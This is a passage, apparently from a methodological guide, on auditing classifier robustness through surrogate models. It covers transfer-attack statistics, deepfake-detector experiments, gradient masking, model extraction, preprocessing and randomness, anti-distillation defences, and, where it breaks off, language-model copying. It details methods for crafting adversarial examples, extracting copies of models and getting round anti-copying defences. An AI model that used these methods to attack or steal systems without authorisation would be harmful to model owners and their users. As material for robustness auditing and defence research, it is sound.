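The proof requires the target to always give the same answer to the same input. Suppose a target randomly mislabels any photograph, altered or not, 5% of the time. If the auditor sent each photograph ten times and counted a failure whenever any answer was wrong, she would report a failure rate of about 40%. For such a target, she should instead report the share of all answers that are wrong. Both rates must also use the same limit, ε. Saving an altered photograph as a JPEG can push some pixels past ε, so she should measure the change in the file she sends.

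### Which failures to count

Suya and colleagues found that attack evaluations generally count only inputs that the model labels correctly before the change. If the auditor had included the 100 photographs that the target already mislabelled, and all of them had stayed mislabelled, she would have reported 590 failures out of 1,000, or 59% instead of 54%. The higher figure is a valid bound on how often the target can be wrong in total, but it mixes ordinary errors with those the attack caused.

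Some testers divide by the number of probes that broke the surrogate, which gives the auditor a rate of 240 out of 400, or 60%. This rate is not a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate. If an attack broke the surrogate on only 10 of 900 photographs and 9 of those 10 also broke the target, the rate would be 90%, even though the target might withstand every allowed change to the other 890.

A tester also has to decide what counts as a wrong answer. Suya and colleagues mention two alternatives to comparing the target's answer with the original correct label. One is to compare it with the target's answer to the original input. Under that rule, the target fails if it classifies a stop sign as "yield" before the change and correctly afterward. The other is to compare it with the correct label of the altered input, which is the right standard if the change may have altered the meaning. In text,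 deleting a single letter can do that, as when "never" becomes "ever".

The auditor can check this by showing people a random sample of the altered photographs that the target misclassified, without the originals or the target's answers. If they don't see the original sign in 5 of 50, about a tenth of her 490 estimated failures should not count as failures, and her estimate falls from 54% to about 49%.

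## How well surrogate results have predicted the target's failures

The target's worst-case failure rate is at least as high as the auditor's transfer rate, but she cannot find out how much higher without the target's gradients. Researchers with access to both models can find out by attacking the target through surrogates, then with its own gradients, and comparing the results. In most recent studies, attacks through a surrogate chosen with no knowledge of the target found only a small share of the failures that a white-box attack found. The share depended heavily on what the two models had in common.

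### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors to classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated. They combined six backbones (network designs, three convolutional and three transformers), two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five training sets (one for each of four types of manipulation, and one with all four). For each detector, they altered 2,000 manipulated images so that the detector would call them real, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each detector served as a surrogate for the other 59, giving 3,540 ordered pairs.

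They used two attacks throughout. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning. CW-EOT searches for a change to the image that makes the surrogate wrong by a clear margin, even when the image is slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or noisy.

AutoAttack and CW-EOT both succeeded more than 99% of the time against the detectors they were made for. Against the other detectors, the average transfer rate was 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT. A tester who picked one surrogate at random would therefore typically have reported that the target withstood about 93% of AutoAttack's attacks or 80% of CW-EOT's, even though a change within the limit could fool the target on almost every image.

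The picture changes if the tester may try every surrogate on every image. Write x_{s,a} for the version of image x that attack a produces on surrogate s. The best-of-many measure counts an image as a failure if any version in the pool makes the target fail:

best(x) = max over all s and a of 1[T(x_{s,a}) ≠ y]

With 59 surrogates and two attacks, each image has 118 versions. best(x) averaged 96.37% over the images that the target first got right.

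This rate is an upper bound on what a tester could achieve by picking one version per image from that pool, because she cannot break the target on an image that none of the 118 versions breaks. Like any transfer rate, it is also a lower bound on the target's worst-case failure rate. Finding a version that works can take up to 118 queries to the target per image, so the auditor might get through only four photographs with her last 500 queries.

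The jump from under 20% to 96% shows that different surrogates broke the target on different images, which an average over surrogates hides. It does not mean that any one surrogate was excellent. If the 118 versions had each succeeded independently about 13% of the time, at least one would have worked on practically every image.

Mamede and colleagues then removed surrogates closely related to the target, meaning any that had the same backbone or whose training set contained all of the target's manipulated images. This left 30 surrogates for a target trained on one type of manipulation and 40 for a target trained on all four. The best-of-many rate fell to 64.48%. The rate for AutoAttack alone fell from 91.90% to 29.71%, while the rate for CW-EOT alone fell from 90.01% to 62.59%.

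Even 64.48% overstates the rate that a tester who knows nothing about the target could expect, since half of the remaining surrogates shared the target's pretraining. The detectors were also not very good outside their specialities. On the mixed test set, they scored a random fake image above a random real one only 75.3% of the time on average. A weak detector probably gets many images right by a small margin, which makes its answers on those images easy to flip, so the rates could be lower for a strong commercial detector.

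### What the better surrogates shared with their targets

To separate the effects of backbone, pretraining and data, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of models that were alike in every other recorded respect. To measure the effect of a shared backbone, for example, they fixed the pretraining and training data of both models, then compared pairs with the same backbone to pairs with different ones. They averaged the differences over all such comparisons.

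| What surrogate and target share | Rise in transfer, AutoAttack | Rise in transfer, CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.34 points | 13.48 points |
| Pretraining | 9.39 points | 21.25 points |
| Training data | 3.19 points | 19.03 points |
| Only the family of backbone (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 points | 7.12 points |

All eight effects were statistically significant and large compared with the average transfer rates of 7% and 20%, so choosing a related surrogate could multiply the failure rate a tester reports.

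However, the best surrogate depends on the attack. A tester using AutoAttack should try hardest to match the target's backbone, and one using CW-EOT should match its pretraining. The researchers did not measure why. AutoAttack may exploit details of how one network design responds to pixels, while CW-EOT's changes, which must survive rotation and noise, may have to exploit features that models learn from shared data. They also found no kind of detector that was a better surrogate in general. For instance, attacks built on transformers did not transfer to convolutional networks significantly better than the reverse.

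Pretraining is the most practical of these for the auditor to match, because many companies start from one of a few public models that she can download. Each of the 60 detectors came from a single training run, so the study does not show how much the rates would change if she retrained the same surrogate.

### Robust surrogates and robust targets

A surrogate and its target can also share adversarial training. A target trained this way is much harder to break, and the results of three studies appear to conflict on whether the surrogate should be trained this way too.

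*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers, mostly with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Replacing ordinary surrogates with robust ones lowered the attacks' success rate against an ordinary target by 35.19 percentage points on average, and raised it against robust targets by 6.42 points. On 1,000 images, the gradients of robust targets were closer in direction to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the architectures were very different. This fits the formula in which transfer depends on the angle between the target's and surrogate's gradients.

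Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found the same pattern with nine attacks and 181 models. But *Defense That Attacks* found that adversarially trained surrogates worked better against every kind of target. It reports only the targets' accuracy after the attack. Subtracting that from their average accuracy on unaltered images gives the accuracy lost, which makes the two studies easier to compare. Both columns below show this loss for ImageNet targets, in percentage points.

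| Surrogate | Target | Fenaux and colleagues, limit 4/255 | *Defense That Attacks*, limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 33.2 | 45.4 |
| Robust | Ordinary | 8.2 | 51.7 |
| Ordinary | Robust | 1.7 | 16.2 |
| Robust | Robust | 4.2 | 51.2 |

(The robust surrogate in the first column of figures is the one that ranked in the middle for robustness.)

The studies agree that a robust surrogate is better against robust targets. They disagree about ordinary targets, and differences in the perturbation limit probably explain most of the disagreement. At 4/255, an attack often cannot break a strongly robust surrogate, so it has less to transfer to the target. The surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* were trained against changes of only 2/255. A standard white-box attack pushed their accuracy below 9% at 5/255, and they offered almost no resistance at 16/255. The paper therefore shows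 that a mildly robust surrogate is useful when large changes are allowed, which does not contradict a finding about strongly robust surrogates and small changes.

Attacks made with robust surrogates lowered accuracy by about the same amount for robust and ordinary targets, 51 to 52 points. Robust targets fell from an average of 64.3% to 13.16%, and ordinary targets fell from 78.3% to 26.58%. The paper also concludes that robust models are especially vulnerable to one another, because the robust targets ended with lower accuracy, but they were less accurate to begin with.

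Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether more robust surrogates produce more successful attacks. They ranked defended classifiers of small photographs by their robustness to white-box AutoAttack, picked one from each tenth of the ranking and used each of the ten to attack the other defended classifiers. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the success of its attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. This is weak evidence of no relationship, because with ten surrogates a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86. All ten surrogates were defended models, so the test doesn't show how defended surrogates compare with undefended ones.

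Testing a robust target only through ordinary surrogates can underestimate its vulnerability. Fenaux and colleagues say most earlier evaluations of transfer attacks tested robust targets this way. On their defended classifiers of small photographs, the best attack from an ordinary surrogate lowered accuracy by 4.61 points, while the best from a robust surrogate lowered it by 17.19 points, or 3.73 times as much.

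In a more extreme case, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, 2026) attacked a robust ResNet-50 through an ordinary ResNet-50, using 500 images that both models labelled correctly. The surrogate therefore had 100% fidelity on the unaltered images, and it shared the target's architecture. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, projected gradient descent on the surrogate made the target mislabel 0.4% of the images, and the best of six more elaborate attacks made it mislabel 2.2%. Projected gradient descent on the target itself made it mislabel 32.2%.

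### Whether surrogate results at least rank the targets correctly

A buyer comparing two products may only need to know which is more robust. If surrogate tests understated every target's failure rate by the same factor, the ranking would still be correct.

Ordinary surrogates can rank models' robustness in the wrong order. Djilani and colleagues tested three adversarially trained networks of different sizes, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. AutoAttack, run directly on each, succeeded 50.53% of the time against the smallest, 43.84% against the middle one and 42.87% against the largest. Ten of their attacks relied on transfer alone, and all ten did worst against the smallest network, although it was the weakest. These attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time against each network, so the differences are small, but a tester with no other evidence would have recommended the weakest network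 as the most robust.

A target that blends a robust model with an ordinary one caused a similar problem. It was among the best of nine robust targets against white-box AutoAttack, yet seven black-box attacks did better against it than against older models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that these attacks did well because their ordinary surrogates resembled the ordinary model in the blend.

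Surrogates with the right kind of training seem to do better. Wang and colleagues attacked four adversarially trained classifiers, both directly and through one another, with projected gradient descent at 4/255:

| Target | Images broken by a direct white-box attack | Images broken through the other three, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 42.0% | 9.8% |
| Swin-B | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 7.1% |
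| ConvNeXt-B | 14.2% | 1.7% |

The surrogates correctly identified the weakest and strongest of the four targets, and the two they put in the wrong order were nearly tied, but four models are too few to establish a rule. The surrogate tests found only between an eighth and a quarter of the failures that the direct attack found. The direct attack took only ten steps, so it may have missed some failures too.

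### How test conditions make transfer look stronger

Many published transfer rates are much higher than these, partly because researchers often allow changes of 16/255 and count any wrong label as a success. Wang and colleagues used seven attacks to alter images against an ordinary ResNet-50, then tested the images on three other ordinary classifiers. With the 16/255 limit and any wrong label counted, the best attack transferred 71.9% of the time on average. When they lowered the limit to 4/255, the best rate fell to 14.3%. When they kept 16/255 but required one particular wrong label, it fell to 11.7%, and with both restrictions it fell to 0.3%. These drops were in transfer, since the same attack still succeeded on the surrogate at least 95% of the time in every case.

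They argue that large changes can damage an image's content so badly that many models fail on it even if the models share no specific weakness. Their own results suggest that this cannot be the whole explanation, because plain projected gradient descent could change pixels by just as much but transferred only 6.2% of the time. The better attacks may do more damage to visible content within the same limit, or they may find weaknesses that the models share. Asking people to label the altered images would help to distinguish between these explanations.

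The 71.9% figure is a sound lower bound on how often the three classifiers can fail at a perturbation limit of 16/255, but quoting it as evidence about changes too small to notice would overstate the result. A tester should therefore report the perturbation limit next to every transfer rate and run the test at the limit that matters for the target's use.

Attacks can transfer well even at a small limit. Wang and colleagues also studied purifiers, which clean an image before a classifier sees it. Changes crafted through one purifier worked against other filtering, compression and diffusion purifiers 80.4% of the time at 4/255. But every system used the same ordinary ResNet-50 behind the purifier, so the attacker already had the target's classifier. The researchers point out that sharing a classifier was not enough by itself, since changes crafted through weak purifiers transferred poorly to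 strong ones. The result is relevant to a tester who knows that the target is a public model behind a secret cleaning step, but an auditor who has had to guess at the whole system should expect less transfer.

### Predicting transfer from internal similarity

If attacks transfer better between related models, a measure of how closely two models are related might predict the transfer rate before anyone runs an attack. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* proposes choosing surrogates by *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the activations (the numbers that neurons produce) inside two networks.

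Neurons in two networks do not correspond one to one, and the networks may not even have the same number of them. CKA avoids this problem by comparing how the networks relate images to one another:

1. Feed the same n images to both networks and record the activations of one layer in each.
2. For every pair of images i and j, multiply the surrogate's two lists of activations entry by entry and add up the products. The result, K_ij, is large if the surrogate treats the two images alike. Do the same for the target to get L_ij.
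3. Centre both tables, so that every row and column averages zero.
4. Compute

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

where the sums run over all pairs. The score is 1 if the tables match up to a constant factor and 0 if they are unrelated.

For example, a surrogate and its target might be compared on four photographs: a stop sign in bright light, a stop sign in dim light, and a yield sign in each. The surrogate's layer has one neuron, which outputs 1 for stop signs and −1 for yield signs. The target's layer has a neuron that does the same and another that outputs 1 for bright photographs and −1 for dim ones. The CKA score between the two layers is about 0.71. It would be 1 if the target's layer had only the sign neuron, and 0 if it had only the brightness neuron.

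The paper suggests including at least one surrogate with a similarity score above about 0.55 and at least one below about 0.35, because most convolutional designs score between 0.32 and 0.57. The reasoning is that a similar surrogate shares more of the target's weaknesses, while a dissimilar one may reveal weaknesses that the similar one lacks. A regression would then estimate risk from the results.

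The paper does not test this procedure or its thresholds experimentally. It cites earlier work for the claim that CKA scores help to estimate how often attacks transfer, but it does not specify the regression or report how accurate the risk estimates are. An organisation that followed the procedure would have a sensible variety of surrogates but would not know the margin of error in its risk estimates.

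The detector experiments partially support the proposal. Mamede and colleagues found that surrogates with different backbones and training data from the target's together still exposed failures on most images, so dissimilar surrogates are worth including. But the same experiments are evidence against ranking surrogates by a single similarity score. Whether a surrogate with the target's backbone would rank above one with its pretraining depends on the attack, so a single score cannot rank them correctly for every attack.

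Like fidelity, a CKA score measured on ordinary images is weak evidence about behaviour on crafted probes. The gradient comparison by Djilani and colleagues is closer to what an attack uses. Wang and colleagues propose a coarser version, which marks each pixel value only as raising the loss, lowering it or hardly affecting it.

An outsider can't see the target's activations or gradients, but she can apply CKA to her own surrogates. If two of them have a CKA score close to 1, she has some reason to drop one and use the queries for a surrogate that differs more from the other.

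### Dividing a query budget among several surrogates

Suppose the auditor has trained five surrogates and has 500 queries left. She could use a single surrogate to craft one version of each of 500 photographs, then send them to the target. If 20% of them make the target fail, her estimate has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

Or she could take 100 photographs at random and send all five versions of each. If each surrogate's versions break the target on 20 photographs, at least one version succeeds on anywhere from 20% to 100% of the photographs, depending on how much the successes overlap. If the successes are independent, the share is about 67%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. This estimate is less precise but a far better lower bound on the worst-case failure rate. She can also move on to the next photograph as soon as one version succeeds. With independent successes,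 she would then need an average of 3.4 queries per photograph, so 500 queries would cover nearly 150 photographs.

She learns which version worked only from the target's answers, but this doesn't bias her result because she chose the photographs at random. If she used the same answers to pick the best surrogate and then reported its rate, that rate would tend to be too high, because it would be the highest of five noisy rates. She would have to measure that surrogate again on fresh photographs. The combined rate also overstates how often an attacker with a single attempt would succeed.

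Adding surrogates helps only if they differ from one another in a way that matters for the target. BASES, one of the attacks that Djilani and colleagues tested, combines many surrogates and uses the target's answers to weight them. Against one of the most robust targets, it succeeded 1.26% of the time with ten ordinary surrogates of different architectures and 12.55% of the time with robust surrogates. White-box AutoAttack succeeded about 26% of the time, so even the better BASES result understated the target's failure rate by more than half.

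An auditor who does not know whether the target had adversarial training should therefore include at least one surrogate with it and one without. Her first few dozen queries may be enough to show which kind works. The owner could also tell her in confidence whether the target had adversarial training. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate how much accuracy under attack a company would lose by making this public, given that attackers could then choose a matching surrogate. The estimated loss was zero in 7 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points in the other 11.

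### From independent surrogates to extracted ones

Almost all the surrogates in these studies were built independently of the target. The auditor's surrogate is extracted from the target's answers, so applying the findings to her case requires an argument.

The target labels about 90% of her 3,500 photographs correctly, so a surrogate trained on its answers and an independent surrogate trained on the correct labels would see different labels for only about 350 of them. The two surrogates would have the same architecture, pretraining and images. Those 350 labels, none of them for an altered image, are unlikely to turn a surrogate that finds a small fraction of the target's failures into one that finds most of them.

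A surrogate trained on such answers probably does not inherit the effects of the target's adversarial training either. A robust target and an ordinary one may give the same labels to nearly all ordinary photographs, as the two ResNet-50s did on those 500 images. If the auditor trains her surrogate on those labels without adversarial training, she gets an ordinary model, and attacks built on ordinary models transfer poorly to robust targets. To get a robust surrogate, she has to apply adversarial training herself.

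The argument is weaker if the target gives more informative answers. Juuti and colleagues got better transfer when the target returned full probabilities, and also when they used the surrogate to compute new queries. Independent surrogates are built without either method, so their results may understate how well attacks transfer from a carefully extracted surrogate.

A simple, direct comparison would show how much extraction contributes to transfer. Researchers could train two surrogates with the same design and inputs, one on the target's answers and one on the correct labels, then use each to attack the target and compare how well the attacks transfer. They would have to repeat this for ordinary and computed queries, and for targets with and without adversarial training.

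The comparisons in this section were possible because the researchers had the weights of every target. Papernot and colleagues did not have the weights of the commercial models they attacked, which Amazon, Google and MetaMind hosted, so they could count failures but could not run a white-box attack to see how many they had missed. This hardly mattered because their failure rates were so high. But if an auditor gets a rate of 3%, the target could be robust, or it could be fragile but unlike her surrogate. More probes from the same surrogate would not tell her which. She would need to try a different kind of surrogate, attack the target directly through its interface, or have the owner run a white-box test.

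## Why surrogate and target come apart

Of the 500 altered photographs that the auditor sent to the target, 160 were false alarms and 10 were misses. Some of these errors come from the surrogate, since many different surrogates fit her 3,500 labels and hers may have the wrong architecture or pretraining. Others come from how the owner trained the target, from the software around it, or from changes the owner made later. The remedy depends on the cause, but measuring how often the surrogate and target agree on ordinary photographs reveals few of these causes.

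### Accurate copies of robust models

In *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples* (2023), Li, Xu and colleagues tried to copy a classifier's resistance to attack as well as its accuracy. Their target was a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object. They built each copy by training a pretrained ResNet-18 on 5,000 photographs of the same kind, labelled by the target. The pretraining had used other photographs and no adversarial training. They then ran AutoAttack directly on the target and on every copy, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

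| Model | Correct on ordinary images | Agreement with the target | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 82.92% | | 47.90% |
| Copy trained on ordinary photographs | 74.12% | 81.58% | 1.92% |
| Copy trained with Papernot's Jacobian rule | 63.96% | 71.36% | 12.08% |
| Copy trained on "uncertain examples" | 71.50% | 82.34% | 29.12% |

The copy trained on ordinary photographs had almost none of the target's robustness. Labels do not show how far away a boundary is, so the copy could give the same labels as the target even with its boundaries much closer to the photographs. Measuring fidelity would not have revealed the difference in robustness, since this copy agreed with the target about as often as the far more robust copy in the last row.

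AutoAttack turned about 97% of this copy's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with about 42% of the target's. A tester who reported the copy's failure rate would more than double the true figure, and many of her probes would be false alarms. She would also miss many real failures, because a search on such a fragile copy finds changes that exploit the copy's own weaknesses, and few of these would break the target. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues used as a surrogate likewise exposed few of its robust counterpart's failures.

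Li and colleagues made the most robust copy by choosing queries that the copy found as confusing as possible:

1. Take a photograph and add a little noise.
2. Change it in ten small steps, within the 8/255 limit, so that the copy's probabilities for the ten labels become as equal as possible.
3. Send the result to the target and record its label.
4. Train the copy on these pairs, then start again with the updated copy.

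The resulting images lie close to where the regions for several labels meet, so each answer helps to place a boundary. The drawback is that a full run takes a million queries, because it passes through the 5,000 photographs 200 times. A shorter run with 400,000 queries still produced a copy that was 26.40% accurate under AutoAttack, but the auditor's 3,500 queries would not cover one pass.

She could instead label her photographs once and apply adversarial training to the surrogate. When Li and colleagues tried this with only 5,000 photographs, the surrogates overfitted. As training continued, they lost accuracy on ordinary images and then some of their robustness. Three methods adapted from earlier work on training robust students reached about 28% accuracy under AutoAttack at their best, but those surrogates agreed with the target on only 63% to 66% of ordinary images. A robust surrogate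 built from few photographs may therefore be a poor copy of the target in other respects.

The surrogate may be too fragile if nearly every probe breaks it but very few of those probes break the target. If probes from an adversarially trained surrogate break the target more often, the original surrogate was probably too fragile.

### Hidden gradients

A surrogate can also find failures that a white-box test misses. Some defences, which Papernot and colleagues describe as *gradient masking*, deprive an attacker of useful gradients but can leave the model's mistakes in place.

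In the four-pixel example, the target answers "stop" when 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₄ − 2.5 is positive. Suppose the owner multiplies this score by 1,000 before converting it to a probability. No label changes, because the score keeps its sign. But the score of the original image rises from 0.4 to 400, which puts the probability of "yield" at about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. A program that uses standard 32-bit numbers rounds the gradient of the loss to zero. The one-step method changes each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, so it leaves the image unchanged. A white-box tester who relied on this method would conclude that the target had withstood the attack. The auditor's surrogate still has a nonzero gradient, and the change she computed on it still changes the target's answer to "yield".

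Papernot and colleagues found the same effect in digit classifiers they had trained on one-step adversarial examples. They attacked each classifier directly, then through a surrogate that had no such training.

| Limit in training | Limit in the attack | Surrogate broken by its own probes | Target broken by the same probes | Target broken by a direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 94.91% | 38.54% | 10.12% |
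| 0.15 | 0.4 | 99.75% | 71.25% | 43.29% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 93.55% | 1.31% | 0.91% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 99.48% | 10.30% | 29.56% |

For the classifier trained with the smaller limit, the surrogate exposed almost four times as many failures as the direct attack at 0.3. Papernot and colleagues conclude that training against small changes only flattens the gradients near the training images, while training against large ones provides real protection. The third row supports their conclusion about large changes, and it also shows that a surrogate's failure rate can greatly overstate the target's. The surrogate failed on 93.55% of the probes and the target on 1.31%, so the target handled nearly all the probes that the surrogate failed on.

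They got a similar result with *defensive distillation*, which trains a network on another network's probabilities in a way that shrinks its gradients. The one-step attack failed when they computed it on the defended network and succeeded when they computed it on a surrogate.

These results show that a surrogate can beat a weak white-box test, but not that it beats white-box access, because the direct attacks took only one step. A tester with the weights could take many steps from several starting points and could also try the surrogate's probes. If those probes break the target more often than her white-box search does at the same limit, the search has missed some successful changes that were available to it.

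Masked gradients in the surrogate have the opposite effect. The search fails to break the surrogate, and the tester mistakes this for robustness and misses the target's failures. She can check for this by raising the perturbation limit until people can no longer recognise the images. Any classifier should then fail most of the time, so if the surrogate still seems robust, the search is at fault.

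### Filters and preprocessing

An online service usually does more than run a model. It may resize or compress a photograph first, and a filter may reject some inputs or answers. The auditor's surrogate imitates the whole service on ordinary photographs, but it may not reproduce how these steps affect a crafted change.

Suppose the service halves each photograph's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels. If a crafted change brightens two pixels in a block and darkens the other two by the same amount, the averaging erases it. The surrogate misclassifies the changed photograph but the target's answer stays the same, so the test gives a false alarm.

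Suppose instead that the service keeps one pixel from each block and discards three, and that ε limits the total length of the change. If the surrogate does not imitate this step, the change computed on it may be spread evenly over all the pixels. Only a quarter of them reach the target, which leaves a change of half the permitted length. Someone who knew which pixels the service keeps could put the whole change there and do about twice the damage. The auditor would miss the failures that only this stronger change can cause.

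*Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (Moshruba and Parsa, 2026) includes an experiment with a mismatch of this kind, in which the target set negative pixel values to zero before using them and the surrogate did not. In one test with images of clothing, the surrogate agreed with this target on 20% of random images, after a correction for randomness in the target's answers. The figure was 63% for a comparable target that lacked this step. Moshruba and Parsa attribute the difference at least partly to the mismatch.

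A filter lets the service reject a photograph without labelling it, which the surrogate cannot do. Suppose 90 of the auditor's 160 false alarms were photographs that the service had rejected. She should report these separately, because she does not know how the model would have labelled them, and the owner might later sell the model without the filter. Filters also make mistakes. If the filter rejects a genuine stop sign because of a little dirt on it, this is a miss, because a surrogate trained only on labels cannot imitate that failure.

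The easiest way to learn about these processing steps is to ask the owner. The auditor can also save a photograph in several sizes and file formats and compare the model's answers. Photographs near a decision boundary work best because small differences in processing are more likely to change their labels.

### Targets that answer at random

If a target sometimes gives different answers to the same input, no surrogate can match it perfectly. Moshruba and Parsa studied this with *spiking neural networks*, in which some neurons communicate through brief pulses. Their networks convert each pixel into random pulses over ten time steps, with more pulses for brighter pixels. Because the pulses differ every time, the same image can get different labels.

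Let p_c(x) be the probability that the target returns label c for input x. A surrogate that always gives the same answer for x can do no better than to choose the most likely label. Its expected agreement with single answers from the target is therefore at most the *output consistency*:

C = (1/n) Σᵢ max_c p_c(xᵢ)

If, for every photograph, the target answers "stop" 70% of the time and "yield" 30% of the time, C is 70%. For the spiking networks, C was 99.7% on ordinary handwritten digits, 80.9% on CIFAR-10 photographs, and 63.6% on random images sent to the digit classifier.

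Randomness causes more trouble when it affects the training labels. Moshruba and Parsa used Papernot's method to copy an ordinary digit classifier and a spiking one, with 102,400 queries each. They then copied the spiking classifier again, sending each input five times and keeping the most common label, which left only 20,480 different inputs.

| Target and queries | Agreement on test digits | Altered digits that changed the target's answer | Altered digits that produced a chosen wrong label |
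|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, each input once | 96.1% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
| Spiking, each input once | 90.3% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| Spiking, each input five times | 90.2% | 63.6% | 12.0% |

A tester who sent each input only once would have thought the spiking network much more robust than the ordinary one. Most of that apparent robustness disappeared when the surrogate learned from cleaner labels, even though it agreed with the target no more often on test digits. The noise probably mattered most for the computed queries, which become less like ordinary digits and reach regions where the target's answers are less stable.

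Randomness can also inflate a result. Moshruba and Parsa sent each altered digit to the target only once, so the 63.6% includes some answers that changed by chance. The last column is more reliable, because a random change rarely produces one particular label. The figures are averages over three runs on an easy task. The target's answers on those digits were almost perfectly consistent, so the agreement of about 90% remains unexplained.

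The auditor can detect randomness in the target's answers by sending each of 200 probes twice. If the two answers match for a share A of the probes, the target's output consistency on such probes is between A and √A, apart from sampling error. (Two answers to x match with probability Σ p_c², where p_c is the probability of answer c. This sum is at most the largest p_c and at least its square.) If 170 of the 200 match, A is 85% and the consistency is about 85% to 92%, so even a perfect surrogate would disagree with about 8% to 15% of the target's answers. The probes should be altered photographs, because a target that answers consistently on ordinary photographs can still be inconsistent on altered ones.

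### Answers altered to spoil copying

Some owners alter their models' answers to make them less useful for training a copy. One defence for classifiers changes the probabilities but keeps the labels, so a tester can avoid its effects by training the surrogate on labels alone. Li and colleagues also describe detectors that make the target return wrong labels for suspicious queries.

The owner of a language model can alter the text it produces. *Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the teacher chooses the words of its written reasoning, so that the teacher still solves maths problems but students learn less from it. In a talk on the paper, the speaker described a teacher with 80% accuracy whose altered reasoning reduced the student's accuracy from 62% to about 45%. The reasoning looked mostly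 normal, with occasional oddities such as fragments of code in a problem about schoolchildren's money. There is a limit to how much the owner can alter the text, because, as *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) points out, the outputs that make a model useful can also make it easier to imitate.

The harm these alterations do to a copy depends on how the copier uses the answers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* tested three defences of this kind. One of them, *Antidistillation Sampling*, weakened copies made with a method that generates its own follow-up questions, but it had little effect on two methods that used a fixed set of queries. A surrogate can therefore train well even when the owner has altered the answers.

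Altered answers during training are likely to weaken an auditor's surrogate and lead her to overlook failures, but during the final checks they can make her count too many. Suppose a detector flags her last 500 photographs as suspicious and makes the target give a wrong label to a tenth of those it would have labelled correctly. She would count 25 more failures, raising her estimate from 54% to 59%, even though an ordinary user would have got the right labels for those photographs.

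An honest tester could easily receive altered answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) recommends subtly altering responses to suspected malicious distillation, and an automated system may not be able to tell an audit from such a campaign. In the extraction benchmark, two detectors recognised the queries of the method that writes its own follow-ups, while queries from a fixed pool looked much like normal traffic. An auditor's queries may be similarly easy to detect if she computes them from a surrogate.

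She should have the owner confirm in writing that no such defence applies to her account. With the owner's permission, she can also resend some of her old queries from a second account not used for the audit and compare the answers.

### Updates after the queries

The surrogate imitates the target as it was when the auditor collected the labels. If the owner later fixes a weakness, the surrogate still has it and produces false alarms. The auditor may also miss a weakness that an update introduces, because the surrogate lacks it.

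OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives an example of how large such a change can be. The company ran automated attacks to recover the hidden reasoning its models had produced for an earlier prompt. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* adds that the rate for reasoning about the current prompt fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These are the company's own tests, and both the model and its safeguards had changed, so the figures do not show which change mattered more. But a tester who relied on measurements of the first version would have greatly overestimated how often the attacks succeed against the second.

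An update can make a target differ from its surrogate even if it leaves the target's accuracy unchanged. The copies that Jagielski and colleagues trained with different random choices agreed much less often on altered images than on ordinary ones. Retraining a target on the same data might likewise change few of its answers to ordinary inputs but many of its answers to crafted probes.

The best protection against updates to the target is an agreement that the owner will keep one version available throughout the audit. Without one, the auditor can set aside 100 old probes, preferably ones near a boundary, and send them again before the final checks. If an update had changed the target's answers to 5% of such probes, the chance that all 100 answers would be unchanged is 0.6%. If the target can give different answers to the same probe, she has to compare the number of changes with the number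 she saw before the update. Her report should also give the version and the dates of the queries.

### Language models

Surrogates of language models have the same problems, plus two more that make them the hardest case. The answers are open-ended, so someone has to judge whether two answers agree and whether either is a failure. Much of what a tester wants to know also concerns the target's safeguards, which a surrogate may not learn from the target's answers.

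Several companies have been accused of copying language models. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited an Anthropic report that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions, which Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. The NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies that they allege extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called a similar accusation by the White House "pure slander". The copies were allegedly meant to compete with the originals, so even if the accusations are right, they do not show that the copies fail on the same inputs.

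#### What fidelity means for text

Two good answers to the same question may share few words, so a tester cannot measure fidelity by counting identical answers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* measures it with BERTScore, which uses BERT to represent each word of both answers as a list of numbers that depends on the word's context. BERTScore then matches each word with the most similar word in the other answer and averages the similarities. On the rescaled version the paper uses, unrelated texts score around 0 and identical ones score 1.

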